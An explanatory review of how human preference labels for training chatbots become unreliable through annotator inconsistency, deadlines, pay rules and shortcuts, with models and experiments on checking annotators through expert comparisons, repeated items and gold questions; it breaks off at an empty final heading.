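Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for repeated or similar items. They argue that researchers have worked hard on how to combine annotators' preferences without first checking whether annotators have any. They place labels on a spectrum, with non-attitudes at one end. These are answers people give when they have no opinion but want to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. The idea comes from a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question again months later.

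Constructed preferences lie further along the spectrum. People form them on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so a change of wording or context can change the result. Genuine preferences, at the other end, stay fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues also have a category for measurement artefacts, such as a label from someone who misread the answer or misunderstood the scale.

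Stable labels can still mislead if annotators interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Each could give the same labels on a second pass, and a developer who saw only the labels would mistake their difference in interpretation for a difference in values.

In PRISM (2024), people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of near-identical prompts rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent, but in 71 of those the prompts or answers weren't identical, so the different scores may have been reasonable. A robustness check applied the same similarity threshold to a far larger pool of pairs and found that 55% were inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain why the pools differ so much,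 so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often people change their minds.

The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same chatbot. One person scored a standard friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes because they couldn't identify a plausible preference behind the scores.

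They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a chatbot gave a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same person scored it 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, so the score may have depended on which impression came first. Four were measurement artefacts, including a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the user's question. They judged the last case to be a genuine but unsettled preference.

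These categories depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They assumed that greetings and similar exchanges give people no basis for a preference, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies of that kind as non-attitudes. A careless movement of the slider could have produced the same scores. The researchers examined only inconsistent scores, so the 57% doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

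Unstable scores also do less harm if a developer uses only the order of the answers. Someone who scores answers A and B at 80 and 60 one day and at 60 and 40 the next still prefers A. The repeated scores in PRISM don't show how often people would reverse a pairwise comparison.

Even annotators with real preferences would sometimes reverse their choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an annotator who picks the better answer 73% of the time will repeat their choice 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), compared with 50% for someone who guesses. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that routine projects repeat at least 15 to 20 items per annotator, which they estimate would add 5% to 10% to the cost. Twenty repeats could identify highly consistent annotators but couldn't reliably distinguish a weak preference from guessing, because the standard error would be about 11 percentage points.

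### Two wordings of the same request

The second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings of the same 150 prompts, from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Participants judged requests to a chatbot instead of comparing answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference labels. Li and colleagues also chose many borderline requests to study disagreement.

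No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three equivalent. In those three, 71% of people's ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Both prompts in one pair asked how to manipulate boron levels in a nuclear reactor while overriding its safety systems. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0.

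The average ratings suggest two kinds of inconsistency. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the difference in wording moved ratings in a consistent direction, and collecting more ratings wouldn't remove that gap. Two questions about finding weaknesses in software had almost the same average (48.2 and 49.3), even though 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart, because these differences largely cancelled out.

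Ghafouri and colleagues report that 36% of paired ratings across PluriHarms were inconsistent, but this includes the four pairs of prompts that they judged to differ in severity. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, people had correctly rated the more harmful prompt clearly higher. A stricter count gives 11.6%, including only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and cases where people rated the less harmful prompt clearly higher.

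### The effect of removing inconsistent annotators

To find out whether inconsistency affects majority judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. Three language models first sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm. For every theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts, the researchers then calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

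The random sets contain as many ratings as the theme does. A ratio well below 1 means the person rated prompts on the same theme more similarly than randomly chosen prompts. The researchers treat this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

This differs from rating the same item inconsistently. Suppose one person gives every privacy prompt 20 and every child-harm prompt 80, while another gives 20 to the mild prompts in each theme and 80 to the severe ones. If half the prompts in each theme are severe, the first person has a ratio of 0 and the second has a ratio of about 1. Each might give exactly the same ratings as before if they repeated the task, and the second arguably pays closer attention to the prompts.

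When the researchers split people at the median ratio, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Because the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract instead gives 13.2 points as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent annotators.

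The abstract also reports that filtering changed the majority judgement on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it above or below 50. According to the appendix, the result changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the abstract's figure may combine the effects of two opposite filters.

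The paper doesn't report how many judgements would change if the researchers removed a random half of the people, so even the 11% is hard to interpret. PluriHarms also contains an unusually large share of borderline prompts, which are more likely than others to cross the threshold of 50.

### Inconsistency or an unusual view?

Filtering may also remove people whose views are unusual but real, and the results give this objection some support. People with higher inconsistency ratios rated prompts as less harmful overall (correlation −0.65), so a filter would remove many of the more permissive judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that unstable labels bias the majority. But permissive people may instead distinguish more sharply between mild and severe requests on the same theme, which would raise their ratio.

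Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so a filter for inconsistency is unlikely to exclude an entire demographic group. But these characteristics don't closely predict people's views on harm either. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and that more educated, male and liberal participants gave lower ones. Together, the traits they measured explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% including interactions between traits. These shares are small partly because most of the variation is between prompts. Still, a filter could remove a distinctive set of opinions and leave the demographic mix almost unchanged.

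Exact repetition would be a fairer basis for filtering, because people with unusual but settled views would tend to pass.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference, and that training on it is defensible. In the Bradley-Terry model, this preference corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. They worry that labels from people with no preference, and labels that vary with irrelevant details such as the order of the answers, get the same statistical treatment. They therefore suggest giving some inconsistent labels less weight and excluding only those that appear to carry no information. They say it is an open question whether either approach would produce a better reward model.

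### Why the cause is usually missing

Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that time pressure and forced answers contribute to unstable labels. They recommend an "unsure" option, realistic time limits and pay that doesn't penalise careful work. These are sensible precautions, but their analysis doesn't compare people who had different deadlines, pay or answer options, so it can't show how much any of them would help.

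The datasets behind the tie rates and *Diverging Preferences* have the same limitation. To attribute a change in labels to a deadline or a format, a developer would need to randomly assign comparable annotators to different conditions and publish the condition for each label. Publishing the order of the answers and the time each annotator took would also help identify shortcuts. Few preference datasets even have the same person judge the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because both contain similar prompts rated by the same person, which are rare in more widely used datasets.

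## What annotators report about deadlines, skipping and pay

Developers rarely publish annotators' working conditions, so most of what outsiders know comes from journalists, a trade union and the annotators themselves. They describe short deadlines, rules against skipping, unpaid time and shortcuts. Each of these could change labels predictably, but nobody has published the accounts together with the labels those annotators produced.

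### Less time for each answer

Complaints about deadlines go back at least to 2023, when Bloomberg reported on contractors who checked answers from Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. They sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. In September 2025, The Guardian reported that one Gemini rater's time per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Google relies on thousands of such contractors, according to Tangermann's summary of the story in Futurism. Google said in a statement about a separate dispute, reported by Tom's Hardware, that the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic is responsible for its employees' working conditions.

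A union survey suggests that these aren't isolated cases. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Communications Workers of America produced with TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. More than half of the workers who receive an estimated completion time with each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. The union also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one way that workers lack control over their work. The survey covers data work in general, including rating search results, and gives no separate figure for preference labels.

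A hypothetical example shows how a deadline could affect a label. Two answers contain ten factual claims in total, and the only false one is in the longer answer. Reading both answers takes five minutes, and checking each claim takes two. Annotators check claims in random order until time runs out. Those who find the error choose the shorter answer, while the rest choose the longer one 80% of the time because it looks more thorough.

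| Time allowed | Claims checked | Annotators who choose the accurate answer | Chance that two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | 5 | 60% | 52% |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 36% | 54% |
| 5 minutes | 0 | 20% | 68% |

When annotators have 15 minutes instead of 30, their preference for the accurate answer weakens. At ten minutes the majority prefers the answer with the error, and a reward model trained on these labels would learn to score that answer higher. Fluent prose or tidy formatting could have the same effect as length, since annotators can notice either without checking anything.

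The last column shows a problem for developers who judge label quality by how often annotators agree. When the time limit drops from 15 minutes to five, agreement rises from 52% to 68% while accuracy falls from 60% to 20%. With no time to check, most annotators use the same shortcut and reach the same wrong answer.

In *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement metrics for language data, James (2026) warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and could inflate agreement "for the wrong reasons". The evidence James cites is indirect. One source is a 2022 psychology study of how time pressure changes the way people explore and respond to uncertainty, which wasn't about annotation. A 2024 study of crowdworkers classifying images is closer, and James reports that strict viewing limits reduced both their performance and their satisfaction. Classifying an image usually requires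 much less reading than comparing two long answers, so the effect may not be the same size for preference labelling.

### When annotators can't skip

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic had changed its instructions to contractors who evaluated Gemini. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives both versions. The old guidelines told contractors to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. The new ones told them not to skip prompts that need specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked expertise. Contractors could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it had harmful content that required special consent forms.

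One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content. A spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were only supposed to rate the parts they understood.

Google's defence works if annotators score format and accuracy separately, since someone who can't read code can still see whether an answer is well laid out. It works less well if the developer reduces the judgement to one overall preference. Suppose 40% of the annotators who see a coding prompt understand the code, and 90% of them choose the answer that works. If everyone else skips, the working answer gets 90% of the labels, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2 under the Bradley-Terry formula.

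If the annotators who know nothing about code can't skip, and so choose at random, the working answer's share falls to 66% and the fitted difference to about 0.66. If 80% of them choose the faulty answer because it has neater headings, the working answer gets 48% and narrowly loses, and they have more influence on the result than the annotators who know code.

The developer could prevent this by using the note about missing expertise to remove those labels or give them less weight. But the usual training pair has no field for such a note. Neither Engadget nor Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) reports what Google did with the notes.

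A right to skip wouldn't solve the whole problem either, because annotators who don't recognise that they lack expertise won't skip. Bloomberg had already reported in 2023, in a passage quoted by OSnews, that Google's contractors assessed answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise.

The Gemini case may also have little to do with reward models. Google told TechCrunch and Engadget that these ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and that, in aggregate, they help measure how well its systems work. If so, the no-skip rule would mainly have distorted Google's view of Gemini's quality. It might still have influenced later training decisions, but the reporting contains no evidence that it did.

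### When careful work goes unpaid

In 2026, the Turkey-based news site Bianet published an account from a freelance communications expert it calls Victoria, whose contract forbids her to speak openly. A talent broker hired her for a project at a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Bianet does not name the broker or the laboratory and prints no reply from either.

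The cut-off gives annotators an unusually strong reason to stop checking. For example, an annotator might earn $5 for a 15-minute task, equivalent to $20 an hour. After 14 minutes, she doubts one answer and would need four more minutes to check it. She earns $5 if she submits now, but nothing if she checks and finishes after 18 minutes. On hourly pay, the extra four minutes would have earned her $1.33.

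The rule does the most harm on difficult items. An annotator rarely exceeds the limit when comparing two short answers of obviously different quality, but easily can when comparing two long answers with a subtle error. The annotator would therefore be most likely to guess on the comparisons where careful reading helps most.

Even an ordinary flat rate favours speed. At $5 per task, someone who takes 15 minutes earns $20 an hour and someone who takes 30 earns $10. James notes that flat rates can leave slower or more careful annotators with very low effective wages, and that uniform pay per item causes problems when some items are harder than others. A flat rate reduces the reward for care gradually, while Victoria's client removed it altogether at the time limit.

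The project's workforce tripled around the same time, and other annotators claimed new tasks within seconds. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but she billed only three hours in total over her last two weeks. She couldn't afford to use the spare time to work more carefully, because she wasn't paid for overruns. If overruns were paid, a shortage of work could encourage care, because an annotator who finishes early has nothing to move on to.

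About two thirds of workers in the union survey said they spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% said they spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. The median worker reported 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour. Someone on that schedule who also waits eight unpaid hours earns about $11.80 for each hour at the computer. Such a worker has good reason to accept whatever task arrives, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

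Victoria also described rubrics that kept changing and team leaders who rarely answered questions about them. If a rubric changes mid-project, two annotators can each correctly follow the version they read and still choose different answers. In the dataset, their disagreement would look like a difference in taste or a careless mistake. Her colleagues worried that they would lose their place over one poorly rated task or one missed update. An annotator with that worry may try to guess which label the reviewer wants.

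### Copying a machine's answer or choosing at random

Some annotators use a language model to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. OpenAI's contractors include people who rate and critique ChatGPT's answers, and its projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. All three said that reviewers, who check other contractors' work, must not use AI. Two said that people had been removed for using it, and one contractor said it happened "all the time".

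Another contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Deadlines may therefore be one of several reasons contractors take shortcuts.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies annotators to AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the story, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

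If an annotator asks a language model which answer is better and copies its choice, the dataset records a machine's preference as a person's. A good model might well choose better than a hurried annotator, but the developer has paid for human judgement and doesn't know which labels contain it. Annotators who consult the same model will also repeat its mistakes, so their errors won't cancel out as independent errors might. If the developer later uses these labels to test an automatic judge, the test partly measures whether two language models agree.

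Reviewers may have trouble finding copied choices. OpenAI's project rules bar them from using AI-detection software, which the documents describe as unreliable. They look instead for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and unusually quick work. The first two signs appear only in written comments, so if the task asks only for a preference, speed is the main clue left. But a tight deadline also requires honest annotators to work quickly, and someone who copies an answer can wait before submitting it.

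Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies. This person said they either ignored the results and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer, to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

For a large dataset, the doubt is reasonable. If one label in ten were chosen at random, a true score difference of 1 would come out as 0.89. If one in ten came from someone who deliberately reversed their preference, it would come out as 0.78, the same as with the stray clicks in the earlier example. In both cases, the better answer still gets the higher score. One contractor among hundreds would have a much smaller effect, unless they supplied most of the labels on a narrow topic. A saboteur may therefore do less damage to a reward model than many honest annotators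 who are all in a hurry and favour longer answers.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

Some of these claims have better support than others. TechCrunch saw the no-skip guidance itself, and Google defended the new wording instead of disputing it. Cox had internal documents, and Mercor confirmed both the ban and the policy of removing people who break it. The account of withheld pay rests on one pseudonymous worker and an unnamed client, so outsiders can't check it.

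Together, the accounts are good evidence that the pressures exist, but they don't show how common those pressures are. Journalists and unions are more likely to hear from people with complaints, and satisfied contractors have little reason to risk breaking a confidentiality clause. The union surveyed 160 people, while an estimate in The Nation (2025) puts Google's AI contract workforce alone at up to 12,000. GlobalLogic declined to comment for that article.

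Other annotators describe better conditions. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, told Nieman Lab that rating chatbot answers for the platform Outlier was an "incredibly helpful" source of income. Most of her projects paid an average of $17 to $20 an hour, and she could work whenever she had time. Most of her work came in 30-minute blocks, reviewing real conversations and rating the model's responses with a rubric. In *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, however, Bitter (2026) reported high pay combined with chaotic scheduling and unexplained dismissals.

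It is even harder to say how many labels these conditions changed. An annotator who runs out of time may still choose the answer they would have chosen after another ten minutes. In the made-up case above, 60% of annotators with a 15-minute limit chose the accurate answer, even though only half had found the error. A count of dismissals for AI use wouldn't give the number of copied labels, because it would leave out anyone reviewers missed. The contractor who chose at random would have picked the better answer about half the time.

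### Strain as a source of shared bias

Distress can also change how people judge an answer, even when they have enough time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a framework for studying this possibility. It defines "rater state" as a person's current emotional state, attention and capacity to regulate their reactions. A "rater state shift" is a sustained, systematic change in that state during annotation. The shift becomes a "rater state confound" when the label reflects the person's state instead of a stable judgement of the answers.

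They model the effect as a simple average. Let p₀ be the share of people who would normally prefer answer A, f the fraction of labels that come from people under strain, and δ the change in preference that strain causes. Then:

observed share for A = p₀ + fδ

If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points in those labels, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the fitted score difference moves from 0 to 0.12. The change is small for one pair, but it could recur across thousands of similar prompts, and collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove it. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured f or δ for preference labels.

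Annotators with the same employer, schedule and material may also shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for clustered samples, in which n is the number of people in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between their responses:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

If we also assume a correlation of 0.1 within clusters of 200 people, the design effect is 20.9, so a thousand annotators provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. This makes the bias harder to detect but doesn't make it larger. With 1,000 independent labels, an observed share near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a shift of 3 points would be just about detectable. With 48, the standard error is 7.2 points, and the same shift can't be distinguished from noise.

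Developers usually test a reward model by checking whether it predicts human labels that they kept out of training. This test might not reveal the problem. If the annotators who gave those labels were in the same state as those who labeled the training data, or worked under the same deadline, a reward model that has learned the resulting bias will score well.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained annotators to favour answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay advice. They draw on research showing that people use their own mood as a cue when they judge quality. Their argument is plausible, but the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material. Some annotators may move between moderation and preference labelling, or meet distressing prompts in preference tasks. According to Bianet, Scale AI, which operates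 Outlier, agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included psychological harm from having to evaluate disturbing content. The settlement supports the concern about exposure but does not show how exposure affected the workers' preferences.

The framework includes a plan for a pilot study but no results. Three versions of the Tulu 3 language model would each answer 200 prompts five times, giving 3,000 answers. Some prompts would be about trauma or loneliness, and others would be neutral. Software would measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. The pilot would test whether these measurements are reliable and whether they distinguish between kinds of prompt and stages of training.

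GPT-4o, not people, supplied the preference ratings for Tulu's newly generated comparisons, so even a clear increase in validating language after preference training couldn't show that tired or distressed people had caused it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this. They add that testing their most direct prediction, that annotators come to prefer validating answers more as they see more distressing material, requires data that companies keep private.

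They also suggest looking for sudden changes in labels around events such as a new rubric or vendor policy. The reported cut from 30 minutes to 15 and the no-skip rule are two such events. If annotators began choosing longer answers more often in the week after a cut, while the prompts, models and instructions stayed the same, the shorter deadline would be a likely cause. Only the developers and their vendors have the dated labels needed for that comparison.

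## Paying and checking annotators: models and experiments

Comparing two long answers carefully takes effort from the annotator, but the developer gets most of the benefit and sees only a click. Many employers deal with this problem by inspecting the finished work. A preference label is hard to inspect because careful and careless annotators can both choose either answer.

Economists call this problem moral hazard. They study it with principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) sets the terms of pay and the other (the agent) then decides how hard to work. A developer who wants careful labels needs a check whose results depend on how carefully annotators work, and a rule that ties pay to those results.

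### Two checks and the number of items they need

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator by a single number, η (eta), the share of pairs the annotator judges carefully. When judging carefully, the annotator chooses answer A with probability equal to the share of people who prefer A. On the remaining pairs, the annotator chooses either answer with equal probability.

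They compare two ways of estimating η. In an expert check, an expert labels some of the same pairs, and the developer counts how often the two labels agree. In a self-consistency check, the annotator labels some pairs twice. The expected agreement rates are:

agreement with the expert = (1 + cη) / 2

agreement with oneself = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

Here c is the average alignment between the expert and a careful annotator. For one pair, this alignment is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the careful annotator's chance of choosing A and q is the expert's. It is 1 if both are certain to choose the same answer, 0 if at least one is equally likely to choose either answer, and negative if they lean in opposite directions. Careful annotators change their label on the second showing with probability δ/2, so δ measures how much they waver.

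If every pair has a true score difference of 1, the annotator and the expert each choose the better answer 73% of the time, and c is about 0.21. The table uses c = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. Its last column gives a normal approximation of how many items a developer would have to check to misjudge each kind of annotator only 5% of the time.

| Check | Agreement if careful on 80% of pairs | Agreement if careful on every pair | Items needed to tell them apart |
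|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 58% | 60% | about 6,500 |
| Self-consistency | 86% | 95% | about 110 |

The expert check needs so many items because careful people often disagree about close answers, so a few coin flips barely change the agreement rate. The check can also make an annotator with unusual taste look careless. If c is −0.2, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 40% of the time and a coin flipper 50%. With a bonus for agreeing with the expert, this annotator would earn more by flipping coins than by reading the answers.

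Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated how many items the best possible test would need on real data, even with the exact share of people who preferred each answer. Reducing the errors to a reasonable level would take 100 to 500 items on PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, three public datasets where many pairs are close. Far fewer items are enough on a fourth, Skywork, where most pairs have a clear favourite.

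These figures are much lower than 6,500 mainly because they are lower bounds. For pairs with a true difference of 1, the same bound is about 300 items when the error rates add up to 10%. An expert who always picked the answer most people prefer would need about 1,000 items, and a fallible expert needs thousands. The preference shares behind the estimates are also approximate, because they come from reward models, averaged attribute scores or GPT-4's ratings rather than from asking many people about each pair.

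Checking annotators this way is expensive even under the optimistic estimates. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to relabel several hundred of them. A developer who can afford that could have the expert do the annotation instead, but would then need a way to check the expert's labels.

Developers still use agreement with experts to check annotators. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI applied a "soft" rejection to InstructGPT annotators who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. By the formula above, a fully careful annotator would agree with them on only 61% of pairs with a true difference of 1. A 75% cut-off therefore selects partly for shared taste, unless the test pairs have larger differences. OpenAI wanted this, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

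### When the careless annotator is consistent

The self-consistency check's large advantage depends on a low δ, which Liu, Wang and colleagues assumed and didn't measure. Their expectation that a careful annotator will repeat most labels is reasonable if a 73% share for A means that 73% of people steadily prefer A. But if each person wavers and picks A 73% of the time, a careful annotator would repeat only 61% of labels, 1 − δ would be about 0.21, and the check would need roughly 5,700 items instead of 110. Real annotators probably fall somewhere in between, and published datasets contain too few repeated items to show where.

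The formula also assumes that an annotator who guesses at random on a pair does so both times, which makes carelessness harder to detect. If lapses were independent, an annotator who was careful 80% of the time would repeat 79% of labels instead of 86%, and the check would need only about 40 items.

The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that hurried people flip a coin, because they often follow a rule instead. Suppose that every pair has a true difference of 1, the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and the developer swaps left and right when showing a pair again.

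| What the annotator does | Repeats own label | Agrees with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every pair carefully | 95% | 61% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the answer on the left | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 55% |

Repeating a comparison with the answers swapped exposes an annotator who always clicks on the left. But an annotator who always picks the longer answer gets a perfect consistency score without reading anything, which is higher than a careful annotator's score. If the developer pays for consistency, always picking the longer answer earns the most money for the least work, and a bigger bonus makes it more attractive.

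The expert check does register the length rule, but it would take about 700 items to separate 55% from 61% reliably.

### Threshold bonuses and linear pay

Suppose for now that annotators do flip coins when they aren't careful. The developer announces a pay rule, and the annotator chooses the η that best balances expected pay against effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that each further step in care takes more effort than the last, and that annotators dislike risk, so they would rather have a certain $20 than an even chance of $40 or nothing. The annotator can also turn the job down.

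Their benchmark is the profit a developer would make if it could see η and pay for it directly. They then ask how quickly two simple pay rules approach this benchmark as the number of checked items, n, grows. A threshold bonus adds a fixed sum to base pay if the annotator passes at least k of the n items. Linear pay rises in proportion to the share of items passed. Up to constant factors, the profit lost under each rule is:

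loss with a threshold bonus ≈ 1 / √(I n ln n)

loss with linear pay ≈ 1 / (I n)

Checking 1,000 items instead of 100 cuts the loss under linear pay to a tenth, but under a threshold bonus only to about a quarter. The paper proves that no pay rule can make the loss fall at a faster rate than linear pay does, although another rule might make the loss smaller by a constant factor.

The quantity I (the Fisher information) measures how much each checked item reveals about care:

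I = c² / (1 − c²η*²)

where η* is the level of care the developer would buy if it could see it, and 1 − δ takes the place of c in a self-consistency check. With η* at 0.9 and the values in the first table, a self-consistency item carries about 57 times as much information as an expert item. A developer using linear pay would need 57 times as many expert checks for the same result.

Threshold bonuses do worse because they motivate people only near the pass mark. An annotator well above it gains almost nothing from more care. As more items are checked, the result becomes more predictable, so the annotator can take less care, score just above the mark, and still expect to pass.

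In one of the paper's simulations, the developer checked 100 repeated pairs and paid a bonus for at least 85% consistency. A fully careful annotator would have repeated 99% of labels, but the simulated annotator chose to be careful on 82% of pairs, enough for an expected consistency of about 90%. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proved that the same drift towards the pass mark slows progress for a much broader class of tests.

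The developer can raise the bonus threshold to just below the level of care it wants. But then careful annotators sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck, and because they dislike risk, the developer has to pay them more to stay. Linear pay has no threshold for annotators to ease off towards, because every repeated label is worth the same. Luck also averages out as the number of items grows.

The sums involved may be small. In the paper's illustration, linear pay with 100 checked items loses about 0.04% of the best possible profit. The best of 30 threshold bonuses, all without base pay, loses about 5%. These percentages depend on invented functions for effort, risk and the value of good labels, which nobody has estimated for real annotators.

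A developer also has to find the right bonus. In another simulation, a learning procedure that tried different bonuses came within 0.4% of the best available one, but only after 1,500 rounds of work. At one round a week, that would take about 29 years with a single annotator. A developer could speed this up by pooling many annotators, if they all responded to pay in the same way.

For annotators who don't mind risk, linear pay reaches the benchmark with a single checked item, because only average pay matters to them. But the pay has to vary steeply with the result. With the paper's illustrative effort cost and no better job available, an annotator who flipped coins would on average owe the developer as much as a careful one earned. In practice, developers can withhold pay but can rarely collect money from annotators.

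### Gold questions

Gold questions avoid the disagreement that weakens the expert check. If everyone who reads a pair carefully chooses the same answer, c is 1, and an annotator who is careful on 80% of pairs gets 90% of gold questions right. That annotator has less than a 5% chance of answering 29 in a row correctly. But requiring a perfect score would be harsh, because someone who reads everything but clicks the wrong button 1% of the time would fail the same test about a quarter of the time.

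Liu, Cai and colleagues say that a gold question needs an answer that is certain and must look like the ordinary items, so that annotators treat it the same way. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, and cite work by Checco and colleagues (2018) on how annotators can attack systems that have too few. If a small set is reused often, annotators who share information can learn to recognise the gold questions and save their effort for those.

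To find suitable pairs cheaply, Liu, Cai and colleagues use an existing reward model to select the pairs with the most confident predictions, and suggest that experts then filter the list. On most of six preference datasets, the model correctly predicted over 90% of the recorded preferences among the tenth of pairs with the most confident predictions.

This method is practical, but it tests annotators on the pairs where their care matters least. Another label adds little when the reward model's prediction is already confident, and a good score on easy pairs doesn't prove that an annotator reads the close ones. If the reward model is biased towards length, many of its confident choices will be the longer answer, so an annotator who always picks the longer answer will pass. Developers could reduce this problem by including gold questions in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

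Liu, Cai and colleagues tested gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person compared nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response to get the bonus.

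| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both checks correct | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one check wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Real gold questions separated the more accurate annotators from the less accurate by 11.1 points, compared with 7.0 for instructed checks. The 4.1-point difference is less than a third of one pair per person, so with 45 people in each group it is weak evidence that gold questions separate annotators better.

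The instructed checks were also flawed, because careful readers could fail them. One prompt asked how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad, and the check told people to select the response that gave harmful advice. Anyone who followed the main instruction and chose the safer response would have failed. This may explain part of the smaller gap.

Every participant could earn the bonus, so the experiment tests how well gold questions identify accurate annotators and can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that real gold questions influenced behaviour more strongly, but the figures would be the same if those questions were only better at identifying accurate annotators.

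Developers need a different kind of gold question when a language model suggests a label and a person only reviews it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that paying for accuracy stops working as the suggestions improve. Suppose an annotator will check an item only if doing so earns at least one cent on average. If 90% of suggestions are right, checking changes the result for one item in ten, so the bonus for a correct label has to be at least 10 cents. If 99% are right, it has to be at least a dollar, and the required bonus grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

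The proposed remedy is to plant a small share of items on which the suggestion is wrong. If 5% of items are planted errors and 99% of the other suggestions are right, about 6% of all suggestions are wrong, and the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile falls from a dollar to 17 cents. The same arithmetic applies to annotators who secretly copy a language model's choices, but the developer would need gold questions that the model gets wrong and may not know which model the annotators are copying.

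### Paying annotators to agree with each other

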